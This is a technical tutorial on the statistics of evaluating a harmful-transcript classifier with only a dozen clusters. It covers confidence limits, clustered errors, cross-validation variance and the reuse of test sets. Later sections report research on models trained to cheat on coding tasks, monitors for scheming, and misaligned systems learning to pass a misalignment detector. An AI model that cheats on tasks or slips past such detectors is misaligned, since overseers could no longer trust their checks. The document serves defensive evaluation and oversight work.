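Finally, each cluster must count as either caught or missed, so the developer needs a rule for clusters in which the classifier flagged only some of the transcripts. In the invented results for the grouped folds, the classifier caught eight clusters if one flag is enough, six if it must flag more than half of the transcripts, and five if it must flag them all. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results. Requiring only one flag favours large clusters. The classifier had 20 chances to catch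 cluster A, but a new incident may produce only one transcript. Scoring only the first transcript from each cluster avoids this problem but ignores the other 48 transcripts.

### When the classifier misses some clusters

When there are misses, the lower limit is the recall that would give a result at least as good as the observed one 5% of the time.

| Clusters caught out of 12 | Observed recall | Lower limit |
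|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

These are one-sided versions of the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Many evaluations instead report a normal interval, the observed recall r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). The next table compares two-sided 95% intervals from four methods.

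| Method | 12 of 12 caught | 8 of 12 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.93 |
| Exact | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Wilson | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.86 |
| Bayesian, with every recall equally likely beforehand | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.86 |

If the classifier has perfect recall on 12 clusters, the normal interval has zero width, which would mean we could be certain from those clusters that it never misses. Wilson's interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate value of recall instead of at the observed one.

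In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 independent questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to as often as intended at every size. The exact interval was wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the other two.

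Their recommendation suits a developer who wants a typical error bar, but the exact limit is safer for a claim that recall is at least some value. The simulations averaged over true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a safety claim concerns the top of that range. After 12 catches out of 12, Wilson's one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.82. A classifier with a true recall of 0.81 gets that result 8% of the time, so the limit is too high for that classifier more often than the intended maximum of 5%.

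### Effective sample size

Reducing each cluster to one outcome discards information if the classifier catches some of a cluster's transcripts and misses others. How much independent information those transcripts add depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes (caught or missed) of two transcripts from the same cluster. It is 1 if the classifier always catches or misses whole clusters, and 0 if outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than those of unrelated transcripts.

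We can calculate the effect on the precision of the recall estimate by adding up variances and covariances. This assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to how hard its examples are to detect.

1. Each transcript's outcome has variance r(1 − r), and there are 60 of them.
2. Each ordered pair of siblings adds a covariance of ρr(1 − r). A cluster of m transcripts has m(m − 1) such pairs, and all the clusters together have 610.
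3. The number of transcripts caught therefore has variance r(1 − r)(60 + 610ρ). With independent transcripts it would be 60r(1 − r).
4. The ratio of the two variances is 1 + 10.2ρ. This is the design effect.
5. Dividing 60 by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

The general formula for the design effect is 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of transcripts. M is the size-weighted mean, the average size of the cluster that a random transcript belongs to. For the constructed dataset, M is 670/60, or about 11.2. The ordinary mean is 5, and using it would understate the design effect because most transcripts belong to large clusters.

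| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size for recall | Effective sample size for cluster-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 30 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 5 | 12 |

With a correlation of 1, there are 12 independent outcomes, but the effective sample size is about 5 because recall weights every transcript equally. Cluster A therefore determines a third of the result, and clusters I to L determine a sixtieth each. An average with such unequal weights varies more than a plain average of the same 12 outcomes. Weighting the clusters equally raises the effective sample size to 12 when the correlation is 1, and gives a more precise estimate than weighting the transcripts equally whenever the correlation is above about 0.2.

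Extra transcripts from a large cluster can even make the recall estimate less precise. If the developer found another 20 transcripts of the incident in cluster A, the dataset would grow to 80 harmful transcripts. With a correlation of 0.5, its effective sample size would fall from 10 to 7, because A would then supply half the data. One new unrelated case would raise the effective sample size slightly.

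Clustering makes the false-positive rate less precise too. If the classifier flags either all or none of the 600 benign transcripts from one customer's nightly job, the standard error of a 1% false-positive rate rises from 0.07 to 0.31 percentage points.

### Standard errors for clustered transcripts

Clustered standard errors estimate the effect of clustering directly from the results, so a developer doesn't have to know the correlation in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought them from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. For the invented results, in which the classifier caught 43 of 60 transcripts, the calculation goes as follows.

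1. Overall recall is 43/60, or 0.717.
2. For each cluster, subtract the number of catches expected at that recall from the actual number. Cluster A has 18 catches against an expected 14.3, a difference of 3.7. Cluster C has 2 against 5.7, a difference of −3.7.
3. Square the 12 differences and add them, which gives 53.3.
4. Take the square root and divide by 60. The standard error is 0.122.

The ordinary formula, which ignores the clusters, gives a standard error of 0.058 and a 95% interval of 60% to 83%. Accounting for the clusters widens the interval to 48% to 96%. The implied design effect is 4.4, which corresponds to a within-cluster correlation of about 0.33 and an effective sample size of 14.

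Miller found corrections of similar size in public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error divided by the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about shared passages | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM, questions translated into several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, questions about shared passages | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

At this ratio, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements this kind of analysis for standard evaluation results.

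These benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. The method needs many because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves. With 12, the result can depend almost entirely on which one the classifier misses. The table shows a classifier that catches or misses whole clusters.

| Cluster missed | Recall | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| L, with one transcript | 98.3% | 1.8 points |
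| A, with 20 transcripts | 66.7% | 24.0 points |

The classifier in the second row missed one of 12 kinds of attack, but the interval around its recall starts at 95%. The exact lower limit for 11 clusters out of 12 is 66%. A common correction for small numbers of clusters multiplies the variance by 12/11 and replaces 1.96 with 2.20. It widens the interval for the invented results to between 44% and nearly 100%, but it can't correct a standard error of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered normal intervals also missed the true value too often when there were few questions.

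#### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap by cluster, which can correct a winning score, can also give an interval for recall. The developer computes recall on thousands of draws of 12 clusters and takes the middle 95% of the results. This needs no formula for the standard error, so it also works for measures such as F1. But if the classifier caught everything, every draw gives a recall of 100%, and the interval has no width. If it missed one cluster, 35% of the draws leave that cluster out. No draw can include a kind of attack that isn't in the 12 clusters.

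Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, because the formula gives the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow in small samples, even with independent questions. A developer with a dozen clusters therefore has little reason to prefer the bootstrap for recall.

Bootstrapping over clusters works better in larger evaluations. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of the language model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured how much of the cheating other language models caught as monitors, with each monitor's threshold set at a false-positive rate of 2%. Several trained models had attempted the same tasks, so the researchers calculated intervals by bootstrapping over tasks. One benchmark has hundreds of tasks, enough for the method to be reasonable,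 and the monitors scored 760 instances of cheating on it. However, those instances came from a small number of training runs, and resampling tasks doesn't show how much the catch rates would vary with new runs.

Khursheed and colleagues used far fewer clusters in another evaluation, which looked for undesirable attitudes in the trained models. They sampled 25 answers to each of eight questions and clustered the intervals by question. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers would have an effective sample size of about 15. With a correlation of 1, it would be 8. Clustering by question is right, but eight clusters are too few for the resulting intervals to be reliable.

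#### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical Bayesian model describes how clusters differ as well as how transcripts differ within a cluster. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, θ is the average recall across all possible clusters. Each cluster's recall is drawn from a beta distribution around θ, and the classifier catches each transcript in the cluster with that probability. A parameter d controls how tightly the clusters' recalls gather around θ. The intra-cluster correlation is 1/(d + 1), so a small d means that the classifier tends to catch or miss whole clusters.

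Of the methods they tested on clustered data, only this one gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because they generated the data from the same model, with the same priors for θ and d. In further tests with different true success rates, their Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as normal ones.

With few clusters, the prior for d matters a great deal. Their prior gives a 98% probability that the correlation is above 0.2. That assumption is sensible for harmful clusters, but a perfect result provides little information to correct it. The next table gives the lower limit on θ for three fixed values of the correlation, assuming a uniform prior on θ and a classifier that caught all 60 transcripts.

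| Assumed correlation | 95% lower limit on average recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.79 |

The developer's belief about the correlation therefore moves the limit by 16 points. For a dozen clusters, the best headline figure is the exact limit computed from one outcome per cluster, because it doesn't depend on that belief. A hierarchical model is a useful supplement if the developer reports its result for several assumed correlations.

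### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

The standard deviation of cross-validation scores describes how the folds differ, as Baygin and colleagues point out, though it looks like a simpler measure of uncertainty. In the invented results, recall on the five folds was 90%, 100%, 20%, 90% and 25%, which gives an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 39 points.

Dividing it by √5 gives 17 points, which would be the standard error of the average if the five scores were independent. They aren't, because any two of the five classifiers share three of the four folds they train on, and each cluster is used to test one classifier and train the other four. To derive the effect of this dependence for K folds of equal size, let V be the variance of one fold's score across new datasets, and let γ be the covariance between the scores of two folds.

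1. The average of the K scores has variance V/K + (K − 1)γ/K.
2. The estimate from the spread, which is the sample variance of the fold scores divided by K, has an expected value of (V − γ)/K.
3. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves exactly γ.

If γ is positive, the estimate is too small. Suppose five fold scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error of their average is 6.6 points, but the estimate from their spread will be about 3.7. Anything that raises or lowers all five scores together changes their average but not their spread, so we can't detect it from a single run. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation average is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data.

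The usual shortcut of treating all the held-out outcomes as independent has a similar flaw. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 independent examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered. Intervals calculated from the held-out errors should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time, but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the target. The error rate of a probe with thousands of features and a dozen harmful clusters is at least as difficult to estimate. The exact limits above are therefore likely to be somewhat too high when the 12 outcomes come from cross-validation.

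Bates and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call nested cross-validation. Its inner rounds estimate how far the cross-validation score is likely to be from the truth, unlike those of the method with the same name, which are used to choose settings. Its confidence intervals had approximately correct coverage in many of their examples, all of which used independent data.

Their other main result is a proof that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. In that setting, once the features are fixed, the cross-validation score carries no information about whether this particular model is better or worse than usual. Other models may not behave in exactly the same way, but a developer whose 12 clusters happened to produce an unusually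 poor classifier can't count on cross-validation to show it.

#### Repeated splits

Repeating the split makes the problem easier to overlook. If a developer averages the scores from J random hold-outs and divides their variance by J, the estimated variance of the average shrinks towards zero as J grows, even though no data have been added. Nadeau and Bengio's 2003 correction replaces 1/J with 1/J + n₂/n₁, where n₁ is the number of training examples and n₂ the number of test examples. They derived it by assuming that the correlation between two hold-out scores equals the fraction of the data used for testing.

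With three of 12 clusters held out each time, n₂/n₁ should be 3/9. For ten hold-outs, the factor is then 0.43 instead of 0.10, which roughly doubles the standard error. For 100 hold-outs, it is 0.34 instead of 0.01, so the extra 90 hold-outs barely help. The correction is better than none, but Bates and colleagues object that it relies on sample sizes and the spread of the errors, and so doesn't measure the covariance that causes the problem.

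O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain why repetition helps so little. They divide the variance of a cross-validation score into sampling variance, which comes from having this dataset and not another, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. Repetition reduces only the split noise. K-fold cross-validation has little split noise because every example is tested equally often and is used to train the same number of classifiers. To a first approximation, its variance doesn't depend on K. Their theory assumes independent examples and training sets of equal size, so it doesn't cover clusters as uneven as A to L, but the basic point applies to them too.

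Small samples give wide intervals even when a developer does all of this correctly. With 100 independent examples and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% interval extends about 8.5 percentage points either way. Baygin and colleagues repeat a familiar warning from brain imaging, which Varoquaux discussed in a 2018 paper, that error bars are wide at that field's usual sample sizes. Most brain imaging studies have more independent participants than a safety team has incidents.

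### Comparing two classifiers

A developer often needs to know only which of two classifiers is better. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either one. If both classifiers are tested on the same clusters, an unusually hard cluster lowers both scores, and its effect largely cancels out when the scores are compared. Miller therefore recommends analysing the differences between two models question by question, which gives a more precise comparison whenever the models tend to do badly on the same questions.

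Suppose classifiers X and Y have thresholds set for the same false-positive rate, and the developer scores both on the 12 harmful clusters. Both catch the same three clusters and miss the same four, and only X catches the remaining five. X therefore catches eight clusters in total and Y catches three.

The sign test uses only the five clusters on which classifiers X and Y differ. If the classifiers were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any one of these clusters. The probability that the same classifier does better on all five would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, so even that result is not quite significant at the conventional 5% level.

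| Clusters on which the classifiers differ | Wins for X and Y | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 6 and 0 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 7 and 1 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 8 and 1 | 0.04 |

Counting transcripts instead of clusters would give false confidence. If X caught clusters A and B, Y missed both, and they agreed on everything else, X would do better on 32 transcripts and worse on none. A sign test on transcripts would give a p-value below one in a billion. The same test on clusters would give a p-value of 0.5, because X and Y differ on only two clusters.

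The normal approximation is also misleading here, even with one outcome per cluster. In the comparison with five wins, Miller's formula for paired, clustered differences gives a standard error of 0.14 for a difference of 0.42, and a p-value of about 0.003. This standard error is too small because the formula estimates variation from the 12 observed differences, none of which favours Y, although Y might win on other clusters.

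The sign test ignores the size of each win, so catching 18 of a cluster's 20 transcripts instead of 17 counts as much as catching all 20 instead of none. A permutation test can take size into account. It compares the average difference in recall with the averages produced by every possible combination of signs for the cluster differences. This helps when the classifiers differ on most clusters. If they differ on only five, there are 32 combinations of signs, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is again 2/32.

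Bowyer and colleagues prefer to report the probability that one model is better than the other. A simple version for the five differing clusters treats every win rate for X as equally likely beforehand. After five wins, the probability that X wins more than half the time is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 0.98. This figure depends on the prior, and it doesn't show how much better X is. But if the developer has to deploy one of the two and they cost the same to run, five wins and no losses are a good reason to choose X, though they are weaker support for a published claim that X's method is superior.

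When two models are compared on different clusters of tasks, a difference between the clusters can be mistaken for a difference between the models. Khursheed and colleagues gave the same reward for cheating to an original model and to models trained to follow a written set of rules, and found that monitors caught less of the cheating by the rule-trained models. On one coding benchmark, they then compared only the 70 tasks on which every model had cheated. Each monitor caught the two kinds of model about equally often on these tasks, so most of the gap had come from differences in which tasks each model cheated on.

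A developer can use Miller's sample-size formula to estimate how many clusters a comparison would need. Suppose that, of all the clusters, 25% are caught only by X and 5% only by Y, so their recalls differ by 20 points. Detecting this difference at the 5% significance level with 80% probability takes about 51 independent clusters, more than four times as many as the constructed dataset has.

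## Using the same test examples again

The limits in the previous section assume that earlier results on the same clusters didn't influence the classifier. This is true in the first round of development but rarely afterwards. The developer reads the attacks the classifier missed, changes the classifier to catch them, and scores it again on the same clusters. Recall rises, partly because the classifier is better and partly because the developer already knew what was in the test.

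### How a test example loses its value

In the invented results for the grouped folds, the classifier missed every transcript in clusters E, H, J and L. Suppose the developer reads cluster E and finds that the attacker disguised commands as long strings of random-looking characters. The developer adds a feature that measures such strings, and in the next round the classifier catches cluster E. The developer then makes similar fixes for H, J and L. Suppose also, as in the table, that the first version would catch 67% of new incidents and that each fix adds two percentage points.

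| Round | Cluster fixed | Clusters caught | Recall on the 12 clusters | Recall on new incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 8 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | E | 9 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | H | 10 | 83% | 71% |
| 4 | J | 11 | 92% | 73% |
| 5 | L | 12 | 100% | 75% |

Every fix improved the classifier, but its test score rose by 33 points while its recall on new incidents rose by only eight. The exact lower confidence limit for a perfect test score would put recall at 78% or more, but the true recall is lower.

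If a developer designs a feature after reading cluster E, grouped cross-validation doesn't remove E's influence on the classifier. When E is the test part, the classifier hasn't trained on it but still uses that feature. Nested cross-validation would have to repeat the feature's design without E, which the developer can't do after reading it.

Cross-validation exposes test examples faster than a sealed test set does. With a sealed set, a developer can study the training clusters without reading the test clusters. In cross-validation, each of the 12 clusters is training data in most folds, so the developer has a reason to read them all, and every round produces a new score for each. After studying the misses from one round, the developer may have no unexamined clusters left.

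The harm from reusing test examples depends on how the developer uses the results. In a fixed comparison, the developer scores several versions chosen before seeing any results, as when picking the best configuration within one round. The winning score is too high, but the developer can correct it using the number of versions. In adaptive reuse, earlier scores influence later versions, which makes the error harder to correct. Counting only the versions tested understates the problem, because different scores would have led the developer to test different versions.

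Moving a missed case into the training set is worse. If the developer trains on cluster E and then tests the new classifier on it, detecting E shows only that the classifier recognises an attack it has trained on. No correction can turn that result into evidence about new incidents, so the developer has to exclude E from the score.

### What 12 clusters can support

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its true value, so it can be used to bound the error from reusing test examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies it to fixed comparisons, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to extend this kind of bound to adaptive ones.

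1. For one classifier, chosen before the test, the probability that recall on n independent clusters differs from true recall by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n).
2. For k classifiers chosen before the test, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most k times as large.
3. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)).
4. Suppose the developer instead gets ten pass-or-fail answers and uses each to decide what to try next. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one final classifier. The margin has to cover all of them, so k is 1,024.

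The last column of the table applies the same counting to the exact limit for a perfect result.

| Use of the 12 clusters | k | Margin | Lower limit on recall if the classifier catches all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at one classifier | 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Ten comparisons fixed in advance | 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| A classifier chosen after ten adaptive pass-or-fail answers | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

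If the classifier caught eight of the 12 clusters, a margin of 0.39 would put its recall between 28% and 100%. A margin of 0.67 would rule out almost no possible recall. The developer would need about 530 independent clusters to reduce the margin to 0.10 after ten adaptive answers.

More detailed answers use up the test set faster, because they give the developer more possible paths to follow.

| Answer after each round | Possible answers | Margin after one round | Margin after ten rounds |
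|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Number of clusters caught | 13 | 0.51 | Above 1 |
| Which clusters the classifier caught | 4,096 | 0.71 | Above 1 |

A margin above 1 guarantees nothing, since recall is always between 0 and 1. The table doesn't include reading the missed transcripts, which gives the developer far more information than any of these answers.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds a similar drawback in benchmarks that score models on several criteria and report the best result so far under any weighting. With many criteria, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions, even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately best. Results by cluster are a similar kind of detailed feedback. They belong in the final report, as recommended earlier, but a developer who wants to keep a test set usable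 shouldn't look at them after every round.

All these margins are for the worst case, in which a developer deliberately exploits every answer. Ordinary development will usually cause smaller errors, but the margins show that 12 clusters can't guarantee much after repeated use.

### Two algorithms for reusing a test set

Computer scientists have designed ways to answer many questions from one test set while revealing little about it. Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares each classifier's average result on the training set with its average on the held-out examples. The user chooses a threshold T, a noise rate σ and a budget B.

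1. Add random noise to T.
2. When the developer submits a classifier, calculate its average result on both sets.
3. Draw fresh noise and add it to the noisy threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than this total, return the training average.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with some noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for T.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

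If the classifier hasn't overfitted, the developer learns only that the training average is about right. If it has overfitted, the noise hides the influence of any single holdout example. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the classifiers overfit.

That guarantee requires about 41,000 independent holdout examples for ten classifiers, a budget of one and 95% confidence that every answer is within 0.5 of the truth. Adding more noise can't make up for having only 12 examples. With 12, one of the conditions behind the theorem would require a noise rate of at least 0.33, so a reported recall of 0.67 would typically be off by a third. Another condition would still fail, because it requires at least 20 examples even for this very loose accuracy.

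Thresholdout also works poorly for probes. A probe with thousands of features will often flag every harmful transcript it trained on. If its recall is 100% on the training set and 60% on the holdout set, almost every question will use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training average, so a developer could use recall from grouped cross-validation on the training clusters. This would save some of the budget but wouldn't reduce the number of examples needed.

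#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many versions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The Ladder reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

1. Choose a step size, such as 0.1.
2. Calculate the new classifier's error rate on the test set.
3. If it is lower than the best reported error rate by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and report it as the new best.
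4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Suppose the first classifier catches 8 of the 12 clusters. Its error rate is 0.33, which the Ladder reports as 0.3. A second version that catches 9 has an error rate of 0.25, so the Ladder still reports 0.3. A third version that catches 10 has an error rate of 0.17, and the Ladder reports 0.2. The developer doesn't see small changes that may be luck, and so can't respond to them.

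The guaranteed error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it starts out too large to be useful here. With 12 clusters and the best possible step size, the theorem guarantees only that the tenth reported score is within about 1.4 of the truth. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 takes more than 3,000 independent examples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five colleagues who each ran their own Ladder on the same clusters and shared the answers would have the same effect as one participant with five accounts.

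Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, accepting an improvement only if it is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two classifiers. If the new classifier catches one more of the 12 clusters and otherwise gives the same results, the improvement and the standard error are both exactly 1/12, so the Ladder rejects it. It accepts a gain of two clusters with no losses. But if two equally good classifiers differ on only two clusters, the newer one will do better on both a quarter of the time. The rule sensibly discourages minor tinkering, but it can't show that an accepted improvement is real.

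### Why large benchmarks have held up

In practice, researchers have found less overfitting than the theory allows. Two 2019 studies, by Recht and colleagues and by Roelofs and colleagues, are the usual evidence. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites both for the finding that improvements on heavily reused benchmarks largely carry over to fresh test data.

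Blum and Hardt saw the same in a competition to predict photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples, and a private one used another 8,400. The 50 leading submissions scored, if anything, slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private one.

Blum and Hardt also showed that overfitting is possible on a test set of about that size. They simulated a participant who submits random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels, keeps the submissions that beat chance, and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combined submission much better than chance, although it was right only about half the time on 8,000 other labels. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance. They suggest that there is less overfitting in real competitions because participants often respond only to clear improvements,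 which is roughly what the Ladder enforces.

That explanation assumes that developers can recognise a clear improvement. Suppose one classifier has a true recall of 0.75 and another has 0.70, and their results are independent. On 5,000 independent examples, the better classifier will almost always score higher. On 12 clusters, it will score higher 52% of the time, tie 17% of the time and score lower 31% of the time, so a developer who always keeps the higher scorer will often be choosing by chance. The record of large benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a test set of a dozen clusters would stay reliable if reused in the same way.

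*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that the amount of overfitting also depends on how much the settings affect accuracy. If they barely affect it, tuning causes little overfitting. The wording of the training instructions made a large difference to the probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested, so choosing the wording that scores best on a small test set could cause considerable overfitting.

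### Recent evidence from language models

Large benchmarks may have a good record because successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation by having agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, from recognising images to training a small language model. Each agent could train a model, score it on a validation set, and use that score to decide what to try next.

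A second model then compressed the agent's method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent given only this prompt and the training data, without the validation set or the first agent's code, came close to matching the original performance in most cases. When the researchers instead gave the first agent only one bit of feedback, improved or not improved, it did at least as well as with full scores.

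The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents given short prompts could not reproduce those gains. A developer who reads the missed transcripts has the same kind of access as these agents, but usually not the same instruction.

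Short descriptions offer much less protection when the test set is tiny. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, and no short prompt can describe the peculiarities of so many. But a prompt as short as "look for long strings of random-looking characters" is enough to catch cluster E. Under their formula for one-bit answers, with 5,000 examples, up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 12 clusters, it would be 48 and 96 points.

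Their method does suggest a way to include development in nested cross-validation. If a language-model agent designs the features, the developer can start a fresh agent for each outer fold and show it only that fold's training clusters. The agent for the fold that holds out cluster E then has no memory of E. With five outer folds, this takes six complete development efforts, one for each fold and one for the final classifier. It also requires that nobody put lessons from earlier rounds into the agent's instructions.

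Overfitting can appear even with a thousand examples. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tuned the prompts of language models that watch for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. They tuned the prompts on two sets of 1,000 synthetic transcripts and tested them on 7,500 held-out transcripts that were more realistic. When they started from a one-line prompt, rewriting it to fix the monitor's errors improved both training and test scores. When they started from the best of 15 candidate prompts, up to three rounds of rewriting raised the training score slightly, but the test score generally stayed flat or fell. The exception was one of the two training sets, for which the test score improved significantly.

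Storf and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and found that fixing one kind of error often caused another. The training transcripts were synthetic and the test transcripts were not, so some of the gap may reflect this difference. Even so, a rising score on the examples that guided the rewriting was not a reliable sign of progress.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* reports controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks, showing that detailed feedback can make a leaderboard misleading. It does not establish how often this happens in ordinary development. None of these experiments used a test set as small as a dozen clusters.

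### Selecting with a detector and training against it

Researchers disagree about a similar kind of reuse, in which developers use a detector to help decide which AI system to deploy. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that developers can safely use a detector to reject bad systems even if training a system to pass it would be useless.

In its example, each training idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The detector passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, and a small change can get a misaligned system past it. If developers train against the detector, misaligned systems will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned, so the chance of alignment stays at about 10%. If they instead discard each system that fails and try another idea at random,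 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the systems they try will be aligned and pass, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% will be misaligned and pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The 50% figure holds after any number of rejections only if the attempts are independent and earlier results don't influence later ideas. One commenter on the post objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first attempt fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. The failures are evidence that none of the ideas works, so developers need to report how many attempts they made.

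Adaptive choices also weaken the argument. Suppose developers use each rejection to adjust the next system, and every adjustment doubles the share of misaligned systems that pass, while aligned systems still pass 90% of the time. The chance that a passing system is aligned then falls from 50% to 33% after one adjustment, 20% after two and 11% after three. The doubling is an assumption, but the example shows how a few adaptive selections could remove nearly all the benefit. The post accepts that developers can overfit a validation set but replies that this is far less of a problem in practice than overfitting through training, based on experience that is mostly with large validation sets.

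A response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects a strict division between training measures and validation measures. It argues that some indicators of alignment are more useful for training and others are more useful held back for validation, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment later.

A team may use its 12 clusters of harmful test examples to accept or reject versions of a classifier. If it rejects a version and tries an unrelated design, little information about the clusters carries over into the new design. Editing the rejected version until it catches the clusters it missed is much closer to training on those clusters.

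### Keeping a test set usable

A developer can slow the loss of test examples in several ways, but only new incidents replace them.

| Practice | What it achieves | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Log every look | Shows how many versions the developer compared and which clusters someone has read | Prevent adaptive reuse |
| Give only pass-or-fail answers | Limits what each test reveals | Help the developer understand a miss |
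| Use a separate custodian | Keeps developers from reading the test transcripts | Make a small test set more precise |
| Retire exposed clusters | Removes examples that no longer test anything | Replace them |
| Test new incidents before training on them | Supplies fresh examples | Produce results quickly |

The log should record the version, the date, what each person saw and what they changed next. It should include failed attempts, since these affect how strong the evidence from a later pass is. Keeping a log takes little effort and is useful even in cross-validation, where it can at least show when the score stopped being independent evidence.

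Pass-or-fail answers work best when the team sets the passing mark in advance and stops at the first pass. Until then every answer is a fail, so the answers can't lead development in different directions. Ten attempts therefore need no larger a statistical correction than ten comparisons fixed in advance. If the rule is to catch all 12 clusters and a version passes within ten attempts, the lower limit on recall is 0.64 instead of 0.44. SparseValidate, another algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, extends this idea by answering yes-or-no questions until it has given a set number of yes answers.

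This works only if the developers have no other information about the clusters, so it helps to have a custodian who keeps the transcripts, runs each submitted classifier and returns the answer. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, does part of this by hiding the test labels, limiting how often teams can submit, and ranking the final entries on a private set. With harmful transcripts, the custodian has to withhold the text as well as the labels, because anyone who reads the transcripts can usually see which are attacks.

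Retiring only the clusters that the classifier missed can bias the next test. Suppose a developer studies the four clusters it missed and keeps the eight it caught for the next test. The classifier would then start the next round with a perfect score on those eight, whatever its true recall. The team should retire the whole batch together and use all of it for development.

#### Testing in order of arrival

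The most dependable practice is to test the classifier on each new incident before anyone uses that incident to improve it.

1. Keep a frozen copy of the classifier and threshold currently in service.
2. When someone confirms a new incident, have a person outside the development team check whether it belongs to a known cluster.
3. If it is new, score its first transcript with the frozen classifier and record the result.
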